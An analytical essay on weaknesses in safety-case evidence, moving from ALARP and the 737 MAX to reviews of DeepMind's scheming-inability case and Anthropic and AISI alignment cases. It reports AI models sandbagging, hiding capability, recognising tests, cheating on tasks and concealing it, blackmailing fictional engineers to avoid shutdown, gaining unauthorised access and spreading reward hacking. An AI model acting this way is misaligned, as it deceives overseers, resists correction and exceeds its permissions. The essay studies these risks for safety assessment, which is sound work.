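The rule for risk has a similar problem. In *Interpreting ALARP*, a 2013 paper from the consultancy Adelard, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement looked at real safety cases from several industries and found that safety-case writers often claim the risk of the whole system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is. The writers typically don't justify this step, and it can fail in several ways.

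Hazards can share the cost of a precaution. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement give the example of tools that analyse code without running it, which may cost too much for one system but be worthwhile across several. The same applies to hazards within a system. Suppose a tool costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 3 from each of five hazards. Even with a disproportion factor of 3, each hazard justifies spending only 9, so a team that considers the hazards separately would reject the tool for every one. Together, the five hazards justify spending 15 even without a disproportion factor.

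Hazards can also share a limited resource, such as an operator's attention. An operator may be able to handle any one of several hazards but not all of them at once. A safety case that relies on the operator separately for each hazard counts the same attention several times.

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show how serious combined deficits can be. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly counter an unwanted nose-down movement. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor reading that could cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude,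 and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

A different crew had handled the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, so the pilots' task was possible. But the assessment had not tested whether pilots could do it while dealing with the other alerts. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions when assessing flight controls on all its models, so a single doubt about pilots' reactions affects many safety assessments.

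Precautions can also conflict. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement note that a measure against fire on a submarine may increase the risk of drowning. They add that the risk from a whole system may be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) even when the risk from one part is not. For example, realistic military training exposes trainees to more danger but makes later operations safer. Training only in daylight would reduce the trainees' risk, so the training is not ALARP when considered alone. If separate teams must each justify their own part, they cannot accept more risk in training to make operations safer.

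Much of this also applies to evidence. A test that closes five gaps may look too expensive if it is judged against only one of them. An expert reviewer can be overloaded, just as an operator can, if a safety case relies on that one person to catch errors in forty documents. As with training, a month spent on a shared test oracle may leave a smaller gap open longer than the team responsible for it would like.

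### Ranking deficits in groups

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) lists four kinds of dependence between defeaters. The table applies each kind to the pump and suggests a response to it.

| Kind | How defeaters depend on each other | In the pump | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | If one holds up, another is more likely to | An oracle that wrongly passes background doses may also wrongly pass meal doses | Revise the estimate for one after investigating the other |
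| Effort | Investigating one also provides evidence about another | One analysis of the dose routine looks for both infinite loops and arithmetic errors | Count the effort once and credit it with both results |
| Impact | Repairing the problem behind one makes another irrelevant | A new dose routine removes any doubts that concern only the old one | Investigate the one with the wider repair first |
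| Grouping | Several make sense only when assessed together | The document and the tests each compensate for a gap in the other | Treat them as a single deficit |

A ranking can reverse when the same work resolves several deficits. Suppose three deficits each have an expected benefit of 10 from investigation, and building an independent oracle would resolve any of them for 6 units of effort. Ranked separately, each offers a benefit of about 1.7 per unit of effort. A fourth deficit, with a benefit of 12 and an effort of 4, offers 3 per unit and comes first. But one oracle resolves all three, for a combined benefit of 30, or 5 per unit, so the team should build it before investigating the fourth deficit.

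The benefits add up only if they are separate. If all three deficits concern the same overdose and one repair would prevent it, counting that overdose three times exaggerates the value of the oracle. In the extreme case, resolving all three is worth no more than resolving one, and the fourth deficit should come first after all.

The opposite error occurs with backups. Suppose that an overdose with a loss of 1,000 happens only if both the dosing software and the hardware timer fail, and that there is a 10% chance that each fails. A team that assesses each one by assuming the other works will conclude that neither failure would do harm, and will score both deficits zero. If the failures are independent, there is a 1% chance of both, and the expected loss is 10. If both depend on the same clock chip and always fail together, the expected loss is 100. The most valuable investigation may therefore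 be to find out what the two have in common, which assessing each deficit separately would miss.

A ranking also needs revising after each result. Suppose two defeaters each have a 20% chance of holding up, and there is a 10% chance that both do. If investigation sustains one, the chance for the other rises to 50%. If investigation refutes one, it falls to 12.5%. Bloomfield and Littlewood give a general reason to expect such links. Finding one false assumption suggests the engineers don't understand the system well, which should reduce confidence in their other assumptions.

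If any shared cause were enough to group deficits, they would all belong to one group, since the same engineers wrote the whole safety case. A group is useful for ranking only if one piece of work, such as checking the simulator or building a new oracle, would resolve several of its deficits at once.

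## What is missing from evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Developers of frontier AI often need evidence that a model *cannot* do something, such as deceive the people supervising it, whereas the insulin pump's developers mostly need evidence that the pump does something correctly. AI developers use this evidence in inability arguments, like the cyber-misuse example. These arguments appeal to them because a model too weak to cause a harm is safe whatever its goals are. But a model can fail a test for many reasons other than inability.

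Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in May 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Outside experts reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

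### The argument and its two branches

One branch is about what a scheming model would need. DeepMind claims that it would need two capabilities to cause severe harm:

- **Situational awareness** is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. DeepMind claims that a scheming model needs at least a basic level and cites expert consensus.
- **Stealth** is the ability to get around basic oversight. DeepMind claims that a scheming model needs as much as the most skilled humans have. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good as they are.

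The other branch is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities. If a scheming model needs both, lacking either is enough to make it safe.

The evidence for this branch comes from proxy tasks, artificial exercises that stand in for real tasks. Eleven test situational awareness and five test stealth. In a typical situational awareness task, the model has to notice that a setting prevents it from finishing its work and change the setting. In one stealth task, the model handles customer support tickets and could resolve more by breaking company rules, but it loses points if a checker notices.

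Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives results from 50 attempts at each task. The model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tasks, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth tasks, but it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, which was similar to human performance. The claim that the model lacks the capability therefore depends mainly on the awareness tests.

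DeepMind listed many of the weaknesses itself. The external review gives 20 defeaters and marks ten of them as ones DeepMind had already raised:

- A model may need less stealth than a human because it acts faster, has more opportunities or has some other superhuman skill (three defeaters).
- Developers may oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff, because it produces so much work or because oversight costs money (two).
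- The tasks may be too hard or too specific, so failing them may say little about real situations (two).
- The results may understate what the model can do (two).
- The human baselines, meaning the scores of people who did the same tasks, are few and noisy (one).

DeepMind nevertheless expected its case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk from each doubt or explain why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, these defeaters are still open.

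### How the review worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Stephen Barrett, whose procedure for scoring defeaters appeared earlier, led the team, which included Robin Bloomfield, co-author of Assurance 2.0. Each person first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the first person to speak would not sway the rest. The team then examined the scope of the case, modelled the system, traced ways it could cause harm, checked each step of the argument and weighed the test results. It also built three counter-cases arguing that the case had not justified its conclusion.

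DeepMind had little involvement. It clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

Some of the criticisms are about format. For example, the reviewers fault the case for omitting supporting claims that their preferred notation requires, which was inevitable because DeepMind had not written the case in that notation. Other criticisms would matter in any format. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also did not specify "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

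The reviewers also looked for the "threat modelling and examples" that DeepMind's diagram cites for its claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found only a short paragraph of reasoning and offered two counterexamples to the claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software release.

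Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is well above it and contradicts the claim as DeepMind worded it. The outage shows that ordinary oversight can miss a very damaging change, which makes DeepMind's analogy with employees a weak basis for setting the threshold at "top human level". It doesn't show how much stealth a saboteur would need, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause harm.

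### Do the tasks measure the capability?

The eleven awareness tasks provide less evidence than eleven distinct tests would. According to the reviewers, nine of them test whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its work. The other two each test something different, so there are about three distinct tests. DeepMind defines situational awareness as knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information, but it did not argue that the tasks cover all three.

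The tasks also measure other abilities. A model that understands its situation well may fail them because it uses tools badly or stops too soon.

The stealth tasks have similar problems. The reviewers found that only two of the five meaningfully supported the claim that Gemini lacks stealth. A third gave little support, because a model that plans badly would fail it even if it were stealthy. Gemini matched humans on the other two, which was weak evidence *against* the claim, although one of them measures persuasion more than stealth.

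### Was the model trying?

A test measures a model's ability only if the testers get its best performance, a process called elicitation. Elicitation can fail because the prompts are poor or because the scaffold, the software around the model that helps it plan and act, is weak. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some situational awareness to sandbag. Evaluators therefore have less reason to trust a model's failures on these tests as its situational awareness improves.

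An example with invented figures shows how much sandbagging, or failing tests on purpose, can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability. A model without it always fails the tests, and a model with it fails only 5% of the time when it tries its best. If we assume the model tried its best, a failure lowers the chance that it has the capability to 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.6%. If a capable model would instead fail on purpose half the time, it would fail 52.5% of the time overall, and the same test result would leave a 5.5% chance that it has the capability, which is about ten times as high.

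DeepMind made some effort at elicitation, using a scaffold that prompted the model to reason step by step and reflect. Google also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, which looks more like inability than concealment. But the reviewers found no technique for detecting or preventing sandbagging, and no analysis of how the conclusion would change if it had occurred. How likely a model is to sandbag depends partly on its motives, and assessing those motives requires different evidence.

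Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that the newer model often scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and did much worse on one stealth task. A stronger model probably hasn't lost the ability. The drop could be due to chance, poor elicitation, safety training that makes the model less willing to take part, or sandbagging, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

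### How good is the human comparison?

To say that a model lacks "top human-level" stealth, testers need to know how well the best humans do. A small group of human participants is unlikely to include any of them. If "top" means the best 1% of people, a group of ten chosen at random has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

How much this deficit matters depends on the model's score. If the model scores well below ordinary participants, it is also below the best ones, so a baseline of ordinary participants is enough. But if it matches ordinary participants, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on two stealth tasks, testers can't tell how far it is from the best participants.

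Small samples also make the baseline imprecise. If four out of ten people succeed at a task, the true success rate for people in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A model that succeeds 44% of the time might be much better than people at the task or much worse.

### One method behind both capabilities

The stealth tests are only a partial backup for the awareness tests. If the awareness tests are wrong and Gemini is aware of its situation, the stealth tests may still show that it can't evade oversight. But both sets of tests measure behaviour on artificial tasks, and the same team ran them, so some errors would affect both.

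Further tests can't remove a doubt that applies to all of them, as with the pump tests that relied on one simulator. For example, if poor elicitation spoiled both sets of results, better stealth tasks would not help.

An external group tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm through scheming. This helps a little, because it reduces the chance that DeepMind's own mistakes explain the result. But the group, like DeepMind, observed behaviour, so a model that hid its abilities from DeepMind might have hidden them from the group too. The reviewers note that developers in other safety-critical industries combine testing with evidence such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on the development process.

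### Missing tools and memory

The reviewers modelled the deployed system as 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve its work. They say DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model. This is slightly exaggerated because DeepMind also used a scaffold, but it did not test anything like a full deployment.

This gap can make a test too reassuring. Most of the awareness tasks cover a single session and require the model to discover facts about its setting. In real use, its instructions, documents and memory of earlier sessions may supply those facts, so a model that fails the test may still have the information it needs. The claim about what a scheming model needs would then also be wrong, because such a model would need less awareness than DeepMind assumed.

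The real setting could also be safer than the test, because it has access controls and monitors that the test leaves out. A developer could include these in its argument, but the argument would then depend partly on the controls working, and the developer would need evidence that they do.

### How long does the result last?

DeepMind limited its claim to the models it tested and their immediate successors within four months. The reviewers point out that developers are working hard to improve abilities that make a model more useful but also help it scheme, such as planning and understanding other people's beliefs.

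Google has repeated the tests on newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the largest change:

| Model | Awareness tasks | Stealth tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | No successes on 8 of 11; best result 42% | Rare successes on 3 of 5; similar to humans on 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Solved 3 of 11 | Solved 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Almost 100% on 3 tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently; inconsistent on others | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

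Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the alert threshold, the score at which Google looks more closely at the risk. Google assumes that if a model is below this threshold, no model Google develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. That is reasonable if abilities improve gradually, but the jump to almost 100% on three tasks shows that they can improve suddenly. Google also tests whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, but this helps only if the jump shows up on its general benchmarks.

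### What do "moderate" and "weak" support mean?

For each claim, the reviewers judged how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They used five ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The ratings describe how much the evidence should change someone's opinion, not how likely the claim is to be true.

| Capability | Narrow claim: the model does not reliably show it on these tasks | Broad claim: the model lacks it in deployment |
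|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Moderate | Weak |
| Stealth | Moderate | Weak |

The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any figures would be too subjective, but invented numbers show how the same results can support two claims so differently. Suppose each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the model would fail the tests 95% of the time if either claim were true. If the narrow claim were false, the model would reliably show the capability on tasks like these and might fail only 20% of the time. The failures then raise confidence in the narrow claim to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%.

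The broad claim could be false in ways the tests would miss, for example if the model becomes aware of its situation through its memory. Suppose the model would still fail the tests 70% of the time if the broad claim were false. The same failures then raise confidence in the broad claim only to 0.95 / 1.65, or about 58%. More attempts at the same tasks would do little to close the gap between these figures, because the gap comes from what the tasks leave out.

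### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if the tasks measured the capability perfectly, a finite number of runs could not rule out a low success rate. Suppose the model succeeds at something dangerous with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no successes in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no run succeeds, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher p would make the result even less likely. When n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

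| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Fifty failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of a few per cent. A model with a 1% success rate would still have about a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 runs without a success. If the model succeeds once in n runs, the upper bound on its success rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 runs.

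Across all eleven awareness tasks, the model succeeded at least 21 times in 550 attempts, or about 3.8%. Combining only the eight tasks without a success gives 400 runs without a success and an upper bound of 0.75% on the success rate, but this selects those tasks because the model failed them.

Running the tests 30,000 times may not be very difficult. If each run took ten minutes, about 210 copies of the model could finish in a day. It is harder to make the runs representative of real use, since 30,000 attempts at eleven tasks still cover only eleven tasks. The bound also depends on the model trying to succeed. If there is a 10% chance that it is sandbagging, no number of clean runs will remove that doubt.

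The reviewers argue that systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of about one in a billion, and that no known method can show this through behavioural testing alone. That standard may be too strict here, because a low success rate may provide some protection. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and its overseers notice every failure, they will probably catch it before it succeeds. But this depends on good oversight, which is one of the least supported parts of DeepMind's case.

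### What was the case for?

How serious these gaps are depends on what DeepMind used the safety case to decide, and the reviewers could not tell. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised. The safety case appeared in May, and Google's June model card cited it. But in September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

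The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of the reviewers' demands, such as a full log of hazards, were excessive. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own defeaters, and commended DeepMind for making the tests public. They said the gaps reflect the state of the field. A vaguer case would have given them much less to criticise, so counting defeaters would be an unfair way to compare DeepMind with companies that publish less.

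The defence that the case was only research became weaker in November 2025. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. According to the same report, Google had not attached explicit risk acceptance criteria to the stealth and situational awareness tests, yet it used them to discount a worrying result. Because Google dismissed the evidence of deception by citing the model's lack of capability, it can't then cite the model's honesty to dismiss the possibility of sandbagging.

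Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated ten days before the external review, makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". Google carries out periodic risk assessments of any model that reaches this level. If a model reaches none of the levels in the framework, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. A false negative on the stealth and situational awareness tests could therefore leave a model without the risk assessments it should have received.

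Other developers and researchers have had similar problems. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) claimed that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but said it was not highly confident in its elicitation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates DeepMind's argument and makes some hidden steps explicit, including the assumption that human and AI stealth are equivalent. It does not develop the branch about test results.

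AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation, and its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has another on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which covers sandbagging.

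### Which gaps should DeepMind close first?

We can rank the deficits by asking what depends on each one, what else covers it, how much work it would take to close, and whether closing it could change a decision. The table ranks the deficits for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from most to least urgent. Its entries are rough judgements that people with access to the model might revise.

| Deficit | What depends on it | What else covers it | Cost to close | Could it change the decision? |
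|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defined the deployment | The whole case | Nothing | Days | Yes, by excluding risky uses |
| The model may not have been trying | Both sets of tests | Partly, its visible reasoning | Weeks | Yes |
| The tests left out tools and memory | The step from tests to real use | Human oversight, which lacks evidence | Weeks | Yes, by restricting tools or memory |
| The result expires | Every later model | Partly, repeat testing | Days per model | Yes |
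| The awareness tasks are narrow | The stronger half of the evidence | The stealth tests, weakly | Months | Yes |
| All the evidence is behavioural | Both sets of tests | Almost nothing | Months or years | Perhaps |
| The human baselines are noisy | Mainly two stealth tasks | The awareness tests | Weeks | Probably not |
| There are too few runs | The bound for each task | Nothing | Days | Not until the runs are representative |

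Defining the deployment comes first because it takes little effort and because nobody can judge whether a test represents the deployment until it is defined. It may also make some investigations unnecessary. If DeepMind decided that the model would have no lasting memory and no access to critical systems, it would have less need to test what the model could do with them.

DeepMind could address the next two deficits together by rerunning the existing tasks with the tools and memory that the model has in real use, and making a much greater effort to get its best performance. This would take less work than designing new tasks, and it might show that the existing tasks can already reveal a problem.

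The number of runs ranks last, even though adding runs is easy. Going from 50 runs to 1,000 would lower the bound from 6% to 0.3%, but the bound would still come from results on artificial tasks, from a model that may have performed below its ability.

The human baselines are the entry whose rank is most likely to change. They matter little while the awareness tests show inability, because DeepMind's argument needs only one of the two capabilities, stealth or awareness, to be missing. The reviewers reject this structure, arguing that a model with either capability alone could cause severe harm, and recommend that DeepMind show that both are missing. The argument would then depend on the stealth result even if the model failed the awareness tests, and the two tasks on which Gemini matched humans would become a serious problem. The same would happen under DeepMind's own argument if a later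 model passed the awareness tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has already come close to a perfect score on three of them.

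## What is missing from evidence that a model is aligned?

Once a model can cause serious harm, its developer can no longer rely on an inability argument. The developer may instead argue that the model is aligned, meaning that it could cause the harm but won't. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, outlined such a case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). Their top claim is that an AI agent will not take actions that could lead to egregious harm, despite being able to.

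A claim that a model is aligned is harder to support than a claim that it is incapable of causing harm. Failing a task is evidence of inability if the model tried its hardest. To test alignment, evaluators put some harm within the model's reach, and its restraint is informative only if it would show the same restraint when nobody was testing it. The alignment claim also covers situations that nobody has tested. Developers draw on behavioural tests, training results, audits, interpretability and theoretical argument, and each leaves a different gap.

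### What does a low rate of cheating leave unknown?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

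A gap that wide is good evidence that the models differ. The 0.8% is harder to interpret because it is an average across scenarios. A model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 0.8%. If a company mainly uses the model for work like that one scenario, the company should expect far more cheating than the average suggests.

A result for one model is also weak evidence about related models. Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within a week or so of each other. Different tests can lead to different conclusions too. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier version of the model with the lowest cheating rate attacked forbidden targets more often than two older OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have improved the later version, or the two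 tests may measure different tendencies.

Counts of how often models cheat are uncertain. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, though an agent may also find others.

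Most of these tests involve one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, since most agents copied cheats labelled "rejected". A developer who measured a 2% cheating rate in isolated agents could therefore badly underestimate the rate in a team.

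The most serious gap is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the company's tests for misalignment, but that the model had become much better at noticing tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 98%, they will measure 0.1%. The measured rate has fallen by 90%, but the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

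### Training that improves only the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can produce a good test result without making a model much better aligned. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three such tests, called honeypots, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data.

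| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

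Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice data, which was much less like the test, matched the best result with 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did best overall in an audit.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. So there are at least two reasons to distrust Sonnet 4.5's good scores: it recognised tests, and Anthropic had trained it on similar ones.

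Once a model has been trained on a test, passing that test is little evidence that the model is aligned. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time and a misaligned one 20%. Passing then raises confidence that the model is aligned to 83%. If training on the test lets a misaligned model pass 90% of the time, passing raises confidence only to 51%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

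Their better methods also leave a gap, because nobody fully understands why they work. In one step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The team ran most of its experiments on small and medium-sized models and does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

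Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov's team found training that carried over to its audits, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they suggest that developers can check afterwards whether training carried over to a particular new situation, but can't reliably predict whether it will. A safety case has to cover situations that nobody has checked, so it needs that prediction.

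### What can an audit rule out?

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic defines sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

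Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It considered eight ways the model could commit sabotage and made four general claims against all of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Yes |
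| 2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

METR agreed with claim 2, that Anthropic searched for misalignment and found none. This is reassuring only if the search would have found misalignment had there been any. Claim 3 is supposed to establish that, but METR was uncertain about it. Claims 3 and 4 are also largely inability claims, so this case for alignment has some of the same problems as the evidence about capabilities, such as weak elicitation.

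METR gave two main reasons for doubting the search. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise that the scenarios were artificial, and outside testing had found minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed. These misses are a reason to measure how much the assessment overlooks, for example by running it on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have hidden goals. They don't prove that auditors would miss serious problems, since auditors presumably look hardest for those.

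Some errors could affect several results at once. In one set of audits, Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading of Opus 4.6, and two closely related models may overlook the same things. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on secretly completing suspicious tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at completing such tasks secretly than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments.

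Another criticism is that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim. METR rated this a minor issue, but it deserves more weight. If nobody decides in advance what counts as counter-evidence, a developer can explain away each bad result. Fixing this would take a few days of discussion and no new experiments.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Public use provides useful evidence, but only after the decision to release the model, and a model might behave well until it had a better opportunity to cause harm. The record can also get worse, and Anthropic has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

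Evidence that one model is aligned also may not apply to the next. METR thought that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be large enough to make the older model's good behaviour weak evidence about the newer one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines a related Anthropic report with the same limit. The report covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

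### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. If they could read its goals directly, it would matter much less whether the model recognised a test. They can't do this yet. Lindsey says his team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to fully understand how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

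The new work includes looking for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of bad behaviour. These methods can provide strong evidence that something is wrong. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the model is aligned, because researchers don't know what share of its reasoning their tools can detect. They can estimate this by planting a hidden goal in a model and looking for it, but a goal that arises naturally in training may look different inside the model.

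Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and developers have relied on it heavily, but it is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety case that was adequate for last year's model may therefore lose one of its main sources of evidence when applied to a new model, even if the new model is just as well behaved.

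### An argument with its gaps marked

AISI's debate sketch has a different weakness from Anthropic's reports. It concerns a future agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The proposed protection is to train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers, on the theory that this will teach it to be honest. Buhl and colleagues rest their case on four claims:

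1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Developers could test much of the first claim, although they would need to know that the agent had not held back during training by avoiding some of its options. The second claim depends on theory. Debate may reward honesty when lies are easier to expose than to defend, but someone must show this for the research questions the agent will face and for the people or systems judging the debate.

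The word "mostly" is also a problem for the fourth claim, because developers need to know which errors the agent makes, and the average error rate doesn't show that. If 1% of an agent's results are false, errors are independent, and ruining a project takes five false results, the chance that five particular results are all false is one in 10 billion. But if safety research makes up 1% of the agent's work, and the agent lies about all of it and nothing else, every safety result is false even though the error rate is still 1%.

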